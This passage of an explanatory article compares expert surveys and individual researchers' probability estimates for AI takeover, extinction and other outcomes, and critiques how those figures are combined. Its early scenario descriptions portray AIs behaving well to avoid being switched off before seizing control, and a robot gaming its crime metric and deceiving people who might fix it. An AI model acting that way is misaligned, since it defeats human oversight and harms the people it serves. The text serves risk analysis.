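Two of the scenarios involve AI that takes control outright. In the fast-takeover scenario, a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. This scenario appeared in the survey as "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett later considered the name a mistake because the book describes many scenarios.

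The influence-seeking scenario involves many AIs instead of one, and training has accidentally given them a drive for influence. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that people might not notice this drive because an AI that wants power has good reason to do its job well, so that it stays switched on and gains control of important resources. It behaves as people want while conditions are stable. A shock that weakens human control could then lead many AIs to pursue their real goals at once, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.

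In the wrong-measures scenario, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The blog post's example is a police robot ordered to reduce the crime rate, which makes crimes as hard as possible to report and then deceives anyone who might close the loophole. As AIs like this run more and more of society, people permanently lose some of their influence. This scenario and the influence-seeking one both come from a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano.

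The last two scenarios do not require misaligned AI. One is a war between humans that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI. For instance, a country might attack before its rival can turn a lead in AI into military dominance. The other is deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using an AI-designed plague or a dictatorship using AI to crush dissent forever.

The scenarios are kinds of cause, so each has to be matched to an outcome before it can contribute to an outcome split:

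| Scenario | Who could hold control afterwards? | Place in an outcome split |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | One AI | AI takeover by a singleton |
| Influence-seeking | Many AIs | AI takeover, possibly multipolar |
| Wrong measures | AIs, with people keeping some influence | AI takeover or partially aligned |
| War | The winners, other survivors or nobody | Depends on who survives |
| Misuse | The people who misused AI, or nobody | Human takeover or extinction |

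### Similar medians, different opinions

None of the five scenarios was rated clearly more likely than the others. The median probability for each was between 10% and 12.5%, compared with 20% for "other scenarios". The means were 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios".

Specialists disagreed about how likely each of the five scenarios was. Every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, but 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and 64% gave at least three of the options no more than 10% each. The middle half of answers for the fast takeover ran from 5% to 20%, and answers differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. Across all the options, this average distance ranged from 9 to 18 points. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option,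 so the actual disagreement was roughly a third to two-thirds of that level.

Respondents' fields explain a little of this. According to the *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* post, which draws on unpublished results, people in government and policy work gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to AI that optimizes for the wrong thing. The differences were roughly 10% versus 15%. The post also calls it surprising that war and misuse did not score higher, because even if the theory behind AI takeover is correct, people could destroy themselves with weaker AI before any system is capable of taking over. One possible explanation is that only permanent disasters count, and humanity could recover from many wars and plagues.

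Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). Some of those who chose "other scenarios" described what they had in mind, and most of these scenarios had no public write-up. A large part of the probability therefore went to catastrophes with no published analysis, and the figures do not show who would hold control after them.

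The combined probability of the three misaligned-AI scenarios (fast takeover, influence-seeking and wrong measures) is the most useful result for estimating the odds of AI takeover. The median respondent put it at 50%. The medians for the three separate scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. Their sum can differ from the median total when respondents who worry about misaligned AI favor different scenarios.

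Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for the fast takeover since their first year in the field. They may have done so to make room for other ways things could go wrong, rather than because they found the scenario less plausible in itself. The probabilities were shares of a fixed total, and most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey.

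### What the definition counted

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett conceded that the scenarios were not fully exclusive. An influence-seeking AI might start a war, or a dictator might try to misuse an AI that then takes charge. The survey had rules for some overlaps. For example, the wrong-measures scenario excluded any catastrophe in which either of the other misaligned-AI scenarios also occurred. But the rules did not cover every overlap, so respondents could classify the remaining cases differently. The three also wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

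Clarke, Carlier and Schuett defined an existential catastrophe "due to AI" as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes harm from using too little AI. If nobody has built very capable AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroys civilization, the war counts as due to AI provided an aligned AI would have prevented it. A critic objected that answers combining harm from too much AI with harm from too little are useless for deciding what to do, because the remedies are opposite. The researchers replied that they had meant to include both, since different decisions could have prevented either, but should have made this clear. Their best guess was that few respondents had thought of cases of too little AI and that the effect on the results was small.

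The definition also covered a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Such a future need not involve misaligned AI, or perhaps even an AI transition. Some of the probability on "other scenarios" may reflect futures like this.

### Why the 50% cannot simply be multiplied

Most surveys of disaster give one figure for every cause, so it is tempting to use the 50% to work out how much of that figure is misaligned AI. The median attendee of the 2026 summit gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Multiplying the two gives

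25% × 50% = 12.5%

for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The rule behind the calculation is sound, since the probability of two things together is the probability of one times the conditional probability of the other. But the rule requires the condition in the second figure to be the same event as in the first, and both figures to belong to one set of beliefs.

Neither requirement holds here. The 25% covers catastrophes from any cause, while the 50% is a share of those due to AI. If attendees thought AI would cause four-fifths of the catastrophes, the answer would fall to 10%. The 2020 definition also has no 2100 deadline, and it includes humanity falling short of its potential, which need not involve extinction or disempowerment. Different groups answered the two questions, more than five years of AI progress apart. Most specialists in 2020 had already revised their view of the fast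 takeover during their careers, so there is little reason to think the 50% stayed fixed afterwards.

Using a single survey removes only some of these problems. According to the same blog post, the 2020 respondents' median probability for an AI catastrophe was about 10%, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Half of 10% is 5%. (The post itself treats the whole 10% as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction, although the figure also covers war, misuse and catastrophes that people survive.) Yet even the 5% can be wrong, because a product of medians is not the median of the products. Three imaginary respondents show how large the error can be:

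| Respondent | Chance of AI catastrophe | Share due to misaligned AI | Chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |

Multiplying the median chance of catastrophe, 25%, by the median share, 50%, again gives 12.5%, but nobody in the table believes a figure close to that. The last column has a median of 2.5% and a mean of about 20%. A sound estimate would multiply each person's own two answers before summarizing the results, but this can't be done with the published figures from 2020.

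### Later surveys of scenarios and risks

The 2020 survey is now mainly evidence of what specialists thought at the time. The researcher Kyle Kilian had begun a separate survey project before he learned of the 2020 results. Its call for participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, asked people to rank individual elements of scenarios, such as how fast AI improves or who develops it, instead of complete scenarios. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) report the results in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They sought answers from AI companies, research groups, defense and intelligence analysts, and alignment forums, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact.

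Respondents gave influence-seeking a likelihood of 65 out of 100. They gave 45 to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. On the spread of the technology, they gave 66 to parity among leading companies in several countries, 49 to wide availability through open-source networks, and 38 to a single lab or government program. Kilian and colleagues interpret the low scores for a fast takeoff and a single developer as a decline in the belief that one group will suddenly pull ahead. This fits what the 2020 respondents reported about their own views.

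The scores are not an outcome split. Respondents rated every condition independently, so the scores for the spread of the technology add up to 153. Rescaling them to total 100 would give 25% for a single developer, but nobody in the survey expressed that opinion. Kilian and colleagues also combined conditions by averaging the scores of each pair, so that human-level general AI (51) together with a competitive takeoff (55) received 53. Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, so 53 cannot be the probability of both. They present the exercise as a way to explore possible futures, not predict them, and Kilian called the questionnaire "rather ambiguous".

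*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey from late 2025 that allows a rough comparison of the dangers. Using the Delphi method, 272 experts assessed 24 risks anonymously over several rounds, in which they read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. As in 2020, no single danger dominated. Assuming that companies and governments take no further measures, the mean probabilities of catastrophe within five years included 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% from the centralization of power, 16.6% from competitive races, and about 17% from AI misalignment.

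A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than in the 2020 survey. A severe cyberattack could cause such losses without changing who governs the world. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both capabilities and weapons. Eighteen of the 24 risks received at least 10%, so together they add up to well over 100%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, because they did not ask for that probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so the averages for different risks come from different groups.

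### Estimates of one power or several

None of these results settles how many powers will be in control after an AI transition. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) covers this directly, with a multipolar world as the alternative. In October 2024, 54 forecasters gave a singleton a combined probability of 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%. By November 2025, the combined probability was 33%, with 59 forecasters. In a group this small, a few people joining or changing their minds can move the figure a lot, so the 17-point drop is weak evidence of a wider shift in opinion. The question is due to resolve in 2050.

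For an older study, *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, the research company Emerj interviewed 32 AI researchers with doctorates about a future in which machines surpass human intelligence. Most answers also favored separate AIs (about 58%), while 21% favored unification and 21% favored neither or both. These proportions match 14, 5 and 5 answers out of 24, so some of the 32 probably gave no usable answer. The percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If everyone thought separate AIs slightly more likely than not, 100% would favor them, but the average probability would be only slightly above 50%. Some researchers expected separate AIs because they doubted that general intelligence was achievable, so their answers do not concern an AI transition.

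Foreign-policy experts disagree sharply about a related question, how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on a scale from two or three capable actors to dozens. Some 46% leaned toward the concentrated end and 54% toward the other, and only 10% chose a position near the middle. Concentration was expected by 61% of those aged 35 to 49 but only 32% of those 65 or older. Respondents could not predict a singleton, because the scale started at two or three actors, and it covered the ability to build advanced AI in 2035 rather than lasting control.

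### What would produce a singleton

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that urges more attention to decentralized futures, observes that most plausible scenarios with early superhuman AI lean toward a single power, either a government that absorbs the leading labs or an AI that escapes human control. The usual reason is that whoever reaches that level first can stop everyone else from catching up.

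The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this reasoning into a simple model with two AIs that both seek power. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the rival survives only if its defense is ready in time. Both need the same takeoff time before they can act, but the rival starts later. A single power results if

attack time < lag time + defense time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 15. A rival 10 days behind has its defense ready on day 25 and survives, but a rival 20 days behind would need until day 35 and loses. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defense to take days, should assign a probability of at least 92% to a single-power outcome.

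Takeoff time appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, which conflicts with the common view that a faster takeoff favors a singleton. In the Emerj interviews, for example, nobody who expected machine intelligence to develop gradually also expected AIs to unite. The two positions are easier to reconcile if speed affects how capable the leader is when it can first act. A more capable leader may need less time to attack, though its rival may also need less time to defend. The outcome then depends on how long the lead is relative to the time an attack takes, and a contest among several well-matched developers would keep the lead short.

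The model assumes that the AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. Dropping this assumption does not clearly favor several powers, because they might agree to become one. In both endings of AI 2027, for example, a detailed scenario of a rapid AI transition published in 2025, the United States and China agree to hand control to a single type of AI. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, one of the scenario's lead writers said that this AI combines the aims of two earlier ones and may in effect behave like both. Some of the researchers Emerj interviewed also expected AIs to unify by consent, either because they would converge on the best algorithms and share data or because a united system would be more stable. Others expected one winner because the company with the most data would outgrow the rest.

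Lifland had no strong view on whether there would be one AI or many, but he thought some stronger form of global governance would probably be necessary, since superintelligences might invent weapons that nobody could defend against. Many AIs could then exist under one set of rules, which would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton if the rules lasted and nobody could challenge them. More than 80% of the experts Brandt and Segal surveyed expected AI governance to have little coherence in 2035, but a need for common rules may become pressing only after superintelligence exists.

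### What would keep several powers in place

Emerj's respondents most often cited competition as their reason for expecting separate AIs. Companies compete for markets and guard their intellectual property, and governments would be reluctant to merge their military systems with a rival's. The economist Robin Hanson added that coordination is very hard and that civilization is getting better at it too slowly for AIs to coordinate easily on a global scale. This argument assumes that no leader can defeat the others, so it is strongest when leads are short and defense is easy. Several researchers also thought that specialized systems would remain more efficient than a general one. This is a weaker reason to expect several powers, since one government or one AI could own many specialized systems.

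Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised an argument for lasting pluralism from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that AIs with different goals would need to trade and so would want something like property rights. An AI that seized the possessions of obsolete humans would set a dangerous precedent, since more capable AIs might one day do the same to it. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so eventually an AI would not need to fear more capable successors. Filan answered that reaching those limits might take a very long time. The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI advances. Lifland suggested that if everything happens within a few years, there may be one moment when a company, a government or a small group can decide how the future goes, and that choice would matter much more than how many AIs exist later. His median estimate for the time from AI that automates coding to superintelligence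 was two years, but he gave about a one in five chance of ten years or longer.

### Whose values win is a separate question

Since a singleton can have any goals, the 33% on Metaculus covers an AI aligned with all of humanity, an AI obedient to a dictator and an AI that has wiped people out. Lifland argued that if AIs are aligned, what matters is who controls them and sets their rules, not how many there are.

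The number of powers can change an outcome split even when the odds of alignment stay the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, and winning does not depend on its values, there is a 10% chance of an aligned singleton and a 90% chance of AI takeover. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and the result is almost certain to be mixed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs, provided that lasting wars among them are unlikely, because people would have some powerful advocates and could join coalitions.

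Their comparison works only if the AIs' chances of being aligned are largely independent. Developers who use similar training methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where every AI is aligned or none is, a world with many AIs has the same 10% chance of alignment as a world with one, and hardly any chance of a mixture.

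## Breakdowns published by individual researchers

One person's probabilities come from a single set of beliefs, so a reader can combine them in ways that survey medians don't allow. Paul Christiano published the fullest well-known breakdown of this kind in April 2023, using the categories described earlier.

### Christiano's 22%, 20% and 46%

Christiano put AI takeover at 22%, with 15% for a takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% for one by smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave 20% to most people dying within ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of these 20 points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9. He gave 46% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within the same ten years. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes,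 and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

The three figures overlap, but they can be rearranged as separate branches:

| Branch | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive those ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die of other causes | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
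| None of these | 54% |

The tree simplifies Christiano's view slightly. He set no deadline for takeover, although he thought almost all of the probability fell within the ten years. He also conceded that he had been imprecise in treating the death of most people from other causes as roughly equivalent to extinction. The two takeover branches are equal, but people may survive fewer than half of all takeovers because, as one reader pointed out, some may die after the ten years. If another 3 percentage points of takeovers killed most people after that period, deadly takeovers would make up 14 of the 22 points, or 64%.

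Christiano's 54% is the probability that humanity has not ruined its future within ten years, which is broader than the probability of aligned AI. It includes outcomes where an AI faithfully serves everyone, where rival powers have not yet settled who controls what, and where the future is mediocre but could still improve. Christiano gave no separate probability for any of these.

A commenter on a set of charts of Christiano's numbers objected that "good" and "irreversibly damaged" leave out too much. If AI let one immortal dictator hold all political power, whether that permanently ruined the future would depend on how the dictator's mind developed over centuries. The dictatorship might last a thousand years and then give way to something better, which would make it neither a good outcome nor an irreversible one. Human takeovers therefore belong in the 15% if they are permanent and terrible,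 and in the 54% if they end or turn out well.

Partially aligned outcomes are also spread across Christiano's categories. He thought people would survive a takeover mainly because the AIs cared about them a little. Much of the probability he gave to takeovers that people survive therefore covers futures in which human values keep some small influence.

### How firm the numbers are

Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, so even the first digit is unreliable. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. If his 46% for irreversible damage moved that much, the probability of avoiding such damage would range from 34% to 67%, and the more likely outcome would change from day to day. Only his 15% for takeover by AI that people build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring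 to that figure, and was even less inclined to recommend deferring to the others.

The estimates also depend on how hard people try to avoid takeover. If nobody tried, Christiano would raise the 15% to about 50%, and if that never changed, he thought eventual takeover 80–90% likely. Another participant in the discussion gave at least 95% to a bad outcome if efforts at governance failed. Christiano found such conditions ambiguous because it is hard to say what counts as effort, but he thought the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement. He had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be. His 22% therefore combines uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment, which may be the same for every civilization, with a guess about how much effort humanity will make.

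One commenter reached similar figures by a short calculation. He set aside a third of the probability for futures that would not fit his categories. Within the remaining 67%, he allowed a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse, and otherwise gave 60% to people solving alignment before any AI could take over and 40% to takeover coming first:

takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24%

misuse catastrophe: 67% × 10% = 7%

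fine: 67% × 90% × 60% = 36%

The commenter noticed that many of these were close to Christiano's numbers and guessed that the similarity mostly showed how little information such credences carry. If the unclassified third is excluded, the remaining futures divide into 46% bad and 54% fine, exactly Christiano's totals. But takeover accounts for 36 of the commenter's 46 points, compared with 22 of Christiano's, because the commenter doubted that anything else was likely to derail civilization.

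Their agreement is weak evidence because both were guessing about the same unprecedented event rather than drawing on separate observations, and people who are unsure tend to choose middling numbers. Christiano replied that his probabilities added little to three general claims: that AI takeover is a realistic possibility, that the world will be changing very fast when powerful AI arrives, and that civilization is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover or other lasting failures. He had published the numbers largely to prevent confusion after people misread a few he gave on a podcast.

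Christiano's opinion has probably changed since his 2023 breakdown. Semafor reported in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that he had announced he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. He did not give a new percentage.

### Estimates of takeover and extinction from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent estimates by individual researchers give a probability for one bad outcome and do not split the remaining probability among other outcomes. In a 2026 written discussion of the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the probability of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. He expected takeover to be the main cause of any massive loss of life in that period, although he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that many people might survive a takeover.

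Shlegeris's 35% is a different quantity from Christiano's 22% because it has a ten-year deadline, so it already accounts for the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives late. Shlegeris did not say how likely he thought such AI was to arrive within the decade. If he had put it at 70%, for example, his estimate would imply even odds of takeover once it arrived.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he personally considered this more than 10% likely within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). He wrote this after a colleague resigned with a public warning about the danger of extinction. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reported that he was worried about systems that may come soon and considered the risk from existing models low. His figure is a minimum and covers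 only extinction. If half of all takeovers left some people alive, a 10% chance of extinction by takeover would imply a 20% chance of takeover.

Well-known figures in the industry have given looser numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, also from September 2026, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10–20% but said that any such estimate is a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The range from 10% to 99.99% reflects both disagreement and different definitions of "doom".

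The definition of a bad outcome can matter more than the headline number. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction by that date makes up at least three-quarters of his doom estimate. A reader who compared these figures with Christiano's gave 60% for doom but only 10% for extinction by 2050, which is one-sixth of the reader's doom estimate. The reader's estimate for doom is five times Buterin's, but their estimates for extinction by 2050 are about equal.

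Estimates also change as other people repeat them. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, discussed below, listed the forecaster Eli Lifland and the writer Scott Alexander at about one in three, Carl Shulman at 20% and Toby Ord at about 10%, without saying which outcomes the figures covered. Alexander's own figure is 20%, or more than 40% under a broader definition.

### Alexander's split

*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, June 2026) comes closer to a full split than any other recent individual estimate. Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate people. He would put the chance at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

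If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs might be partially misaligned, or aligned with a regime that has abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or an engineered plague might intervene on the way to superintelligence. The total chance of a permanently ruined future is then

20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%

This leaves 56%, and both figures are within two percentage points of Christiano's. These two totals don't show most of Alexander's remaining uncertainty about control. The 24% added by the second step is a single figure for partial misalignment, human takeover and war. It excludes some human takeovers, because he thinks most coups would turn out reasonably well. He argues that a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth would have no reason for brutality except sadism, and that as humanity spread through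 space, most people would live too far away to rule. Someone who regarded any permanent dictatorship as a disaster would have to count part of his 56% as bad outcomes.

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that life in 2100 will look like utopia to the people living it, including a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to people today. The 40% may overlap with the 44%. In some of the futures that look like utopia only to their inhabitants, people are very happy with effective entertainment but have given up important parts of human life, which might count as curtailed potential. The probability of a middling future therefore can't be found by subtracting the 40% from the 56%.

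### Multiplying the steps

Several other people have estimated the probability of doom by listing everything that could prevent it, estimating the probability that each would fail, and multiplying those probabilities. If five safeguards each have an 80% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, there is about a 33% chance that all five fail.

Bentham's Bulldog used this method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He named five things that might prevent this and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. The last column follows from his figures:

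| What prevents takeover | Chance if everything above fails | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 63% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 18.9% |
| People notice near misses and shut the AI down | 60% | 4.9% |
| The AI is unable to overpower humanity | 20% | 0.6% |
| Nothing: misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | | 2.6% |

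He gave about another 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. That 8% must already be included in the rows where humanity escapes takeover, most naturally the two where alignment succeeds, because an AI aligned with its owner can still help that owner do something terrible.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher, objects that the calculation commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People who commit it don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have failed, overlook other routes to the same result, and give middling probabilities to every step, so that a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and answered that at each step he was explicitly assuming the earlier safeguards had failed.

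An example shows how much depends on whether he did this thoroughly. Suppose there are three safeguards, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, and if it is hard, each has a 50% chance. Before anyone knows which is true, each safeguard has a 30% chance of failing, and multiplying these figures gives

30% × 30% × 30% = 2.7%

But the failure of one safeguard is evidence that alignment is hard. The probability that it is hard rises from 50% to 83%, which gives the next safeguard a 43% chance of failing. If that fails too, the probability of the hard case rises to 96%, and the last safeguard fails 48% of the time. The correct product is

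30% × 43% × 48% = 6.3%

before rounding of the individual steps. The risk has more than doubled, although nothing has changed except that the calculation takes account of a cause the failures share.

Bentham's Bulldog gives deliberate alignment methods a 70% chance of working if ordinary training fails, the same chance he gave ordinary training. That would be reasonable if he thought deliberate methods were much better. But if the failure of ordinary training persuaded him to lower the 70% to 50%, and the 60% chance of catching the AI in time to 40%, these modest changes would raise his estimate of the chance of takeover from 2.6% to 6.5%.

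Alexander faced the same problem when he considered a pause in AI development. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed the danger and were equally likely in every kind of world, his 20% would fall to 12%. He keeps it at 20%, partly because a pause is more likely under conditions, such as slower progress and visible accidents, that would also make alignment more likely to succeed without one. He also expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger, and admits that he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

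Multiplying probabilities can also exaggerate danger. The reply to Bentham's Bulldog includes an example in which someone divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. The chance of surviving the whole century is then only 37%. Whoever chooses the steps decides which outcome requires a long run of successes, and that outcome will tend to look improbable.

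Liam Robins's estimates show how much else can depend on method. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, set out his reasons for a low figure, which he later gave as 3.38%. In a 2026 sequel he again assigned probabilities to eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom. They produced a 42.22% chance of doom, compared with 37.5% the year before. He then gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%:

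(60% × 0.88%) + (40% × 42.22%) = 17.42%

Robins's final estimate was five times the previous year's, though his view of the eleven claims had hardly changed. Most of the increase came from dropping an earlier method of discounting the claims, because he now considered that method a mistake. The two figures in the average measure different events. The superforecasters were asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, while Robins allows that "doom" can include irreversible harm that kills nobody. He calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. The 80% weight he used the year before would give a result of about 9%.

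### Reasons humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) divide the good outcomes by four ways humanity could survive, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such AI. If neither happens, humanity may survive through alignment, because the AIs' goals keep them from destroying it, or through oversight, because people can reliably detect and disable AIs that would.

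Cappelen and colleagues calculate p(doom) for several imaginary people. Three of them give the following splits once the conditional probabilities are converted into shares of all futures:

| Outcome | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 25% | 18% | 28.5% |
| Alignment | 12.5% | 36% | 13.3% |
| Oversight | 6.25% | 14.4% | 5.3% |
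| Destruction | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% |
| Destruction, given extremely powerful AI | 25% | 30% | 72% |

The last row is the relevant one for how an AI transition ends, because neither plateau includes a completed transition. The moderate optimist's p(doom) is 6% and the alignment fan's is 22%, but once powerful AI exists they differ by only five percentage points, so nearly all their disagreement is about whether it will ever exist.

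Cappelen and colleagues argue that a p(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. To stay at or below 5%, someone who is 80% sure of a plateau in AI progress still has to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work, and they consider both doubtful. Powerful AIs may have goals that conflict with humanity's because resources are scarce and people plan to control the AIs. Oversight would have to be nearly perfect, because they count humanity as surviving only if it lasts a few thousand years. Even a 0.1% risk each year would compound to an 86% risk over two thousand years. This argument depends heavily on the long horizon, and someone who expects the danger to pass once AI is mature would give oversight better odds.

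Their categories don't match the usual meaning of aligned and misaligned. Doom includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AIs hold political control but leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives counts as survival. "Alignment" requires only that the AIs' goals do not lead them to destroy humanity, so an AI that was indifferent to people and left them alone would count as aligned.

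In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that they neglect multipolar outcomes. Many misaligned AIs might exist, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues treat this kind of stable conflict as a limiting case of oversight, even though it doesn't require humans to detect or disable anything. Dung thinks their arguments against oversight don't clearly apply to it, so anyone who estimates the chance of surviving through oversight without considering this case will set p(doom) too high. Adding a category for "other survival stories" does not solve the problem, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they have not imagined.

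He concludes that a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on doom, because the list will miss some, and that a list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound for the same reason. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate would have to be wrong. But the upper bound holds only if each safeguard on the list guarantees survival when it works. Bentham's Bulldog also listed ways to survive, and his 2.6% would be too low as an estimate of all doom, because a dictator or terrorist can still use an AI that has been successfully aligned. Correlation can also invalidate the bound. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no reason to favor any particular estimate, the relationships between the four layers make doom more probable than it first appears.

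### The breakdowns compared

The table below places a probability in a column only if the person's own categories support it. "Misaligned" means that misaligned AI ends up in control or destroys humanity. Nobody gave a separate figure for human takeover or for a multipolar outcome, so both columns are empty. The row for Cappelen and colleagues uses figures from the alignment fan, which are an illustration rather than their own belief.

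| Breakdown | Aligned | Misaligned | Human takeover | Multipolar | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | | 22% | | | 78%: 9% other mass death, 15% other lasting damage, 54% the rest |
| Commenter on Christiano | 36% | 24% | | | 40%: 7% misuse, 33% outside the categories |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Up to 82% | 2.6% | | | At least 15%: AI never built, stopped in time or too weak; the 8% for other routes overlaps with these columns |
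| Shlegeris, 2026 | | 35% within ten years | | | 65% |
| Alexander, 2026 | | At least 20% | | | Up to 80%: 24% other lasting damage, some of it from partly misaligned AI, and 56% the rest |
| Hubinger, 2026 | | | | | 100%: over 10% extinction within ten years |
| Robins, 2026 | | | | | 100%: 17% doom of any kind |
| Cappelen and colleagues, alignment fan | 36%, including indifferent AI | 22% | | | 42%: 28% plateaus, 14% oversight |

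## How much of value survives in each kind of outcome

An outcome split gives the probability of each kind of outcome, but not how good or bad it would be. After an AI takeover, people might live comfortably on Earth while machines use the stars, or every reachable galaxy might be turned into tiny identical objects. Aligned AI might bring about the best future that physics allows, or it might carry out its makers' mistakes. Estimating the value of each outcome is a separate task that depends on moral views as well as predictions. A few people have published numbers for it.

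### Seven grades of future

*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) gives the most detailed set of estimates. Rob Bensinger proposed the main categories, and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supplied the probabilities. Bensinger and Soares grade outcomes by what happens to the part of the universe that a civilization from Earth could reach before cosmic expansion or the defended borders of advanced aliens stopped it.

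| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilizations, where people lead fuller lives and far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
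| Conscious meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
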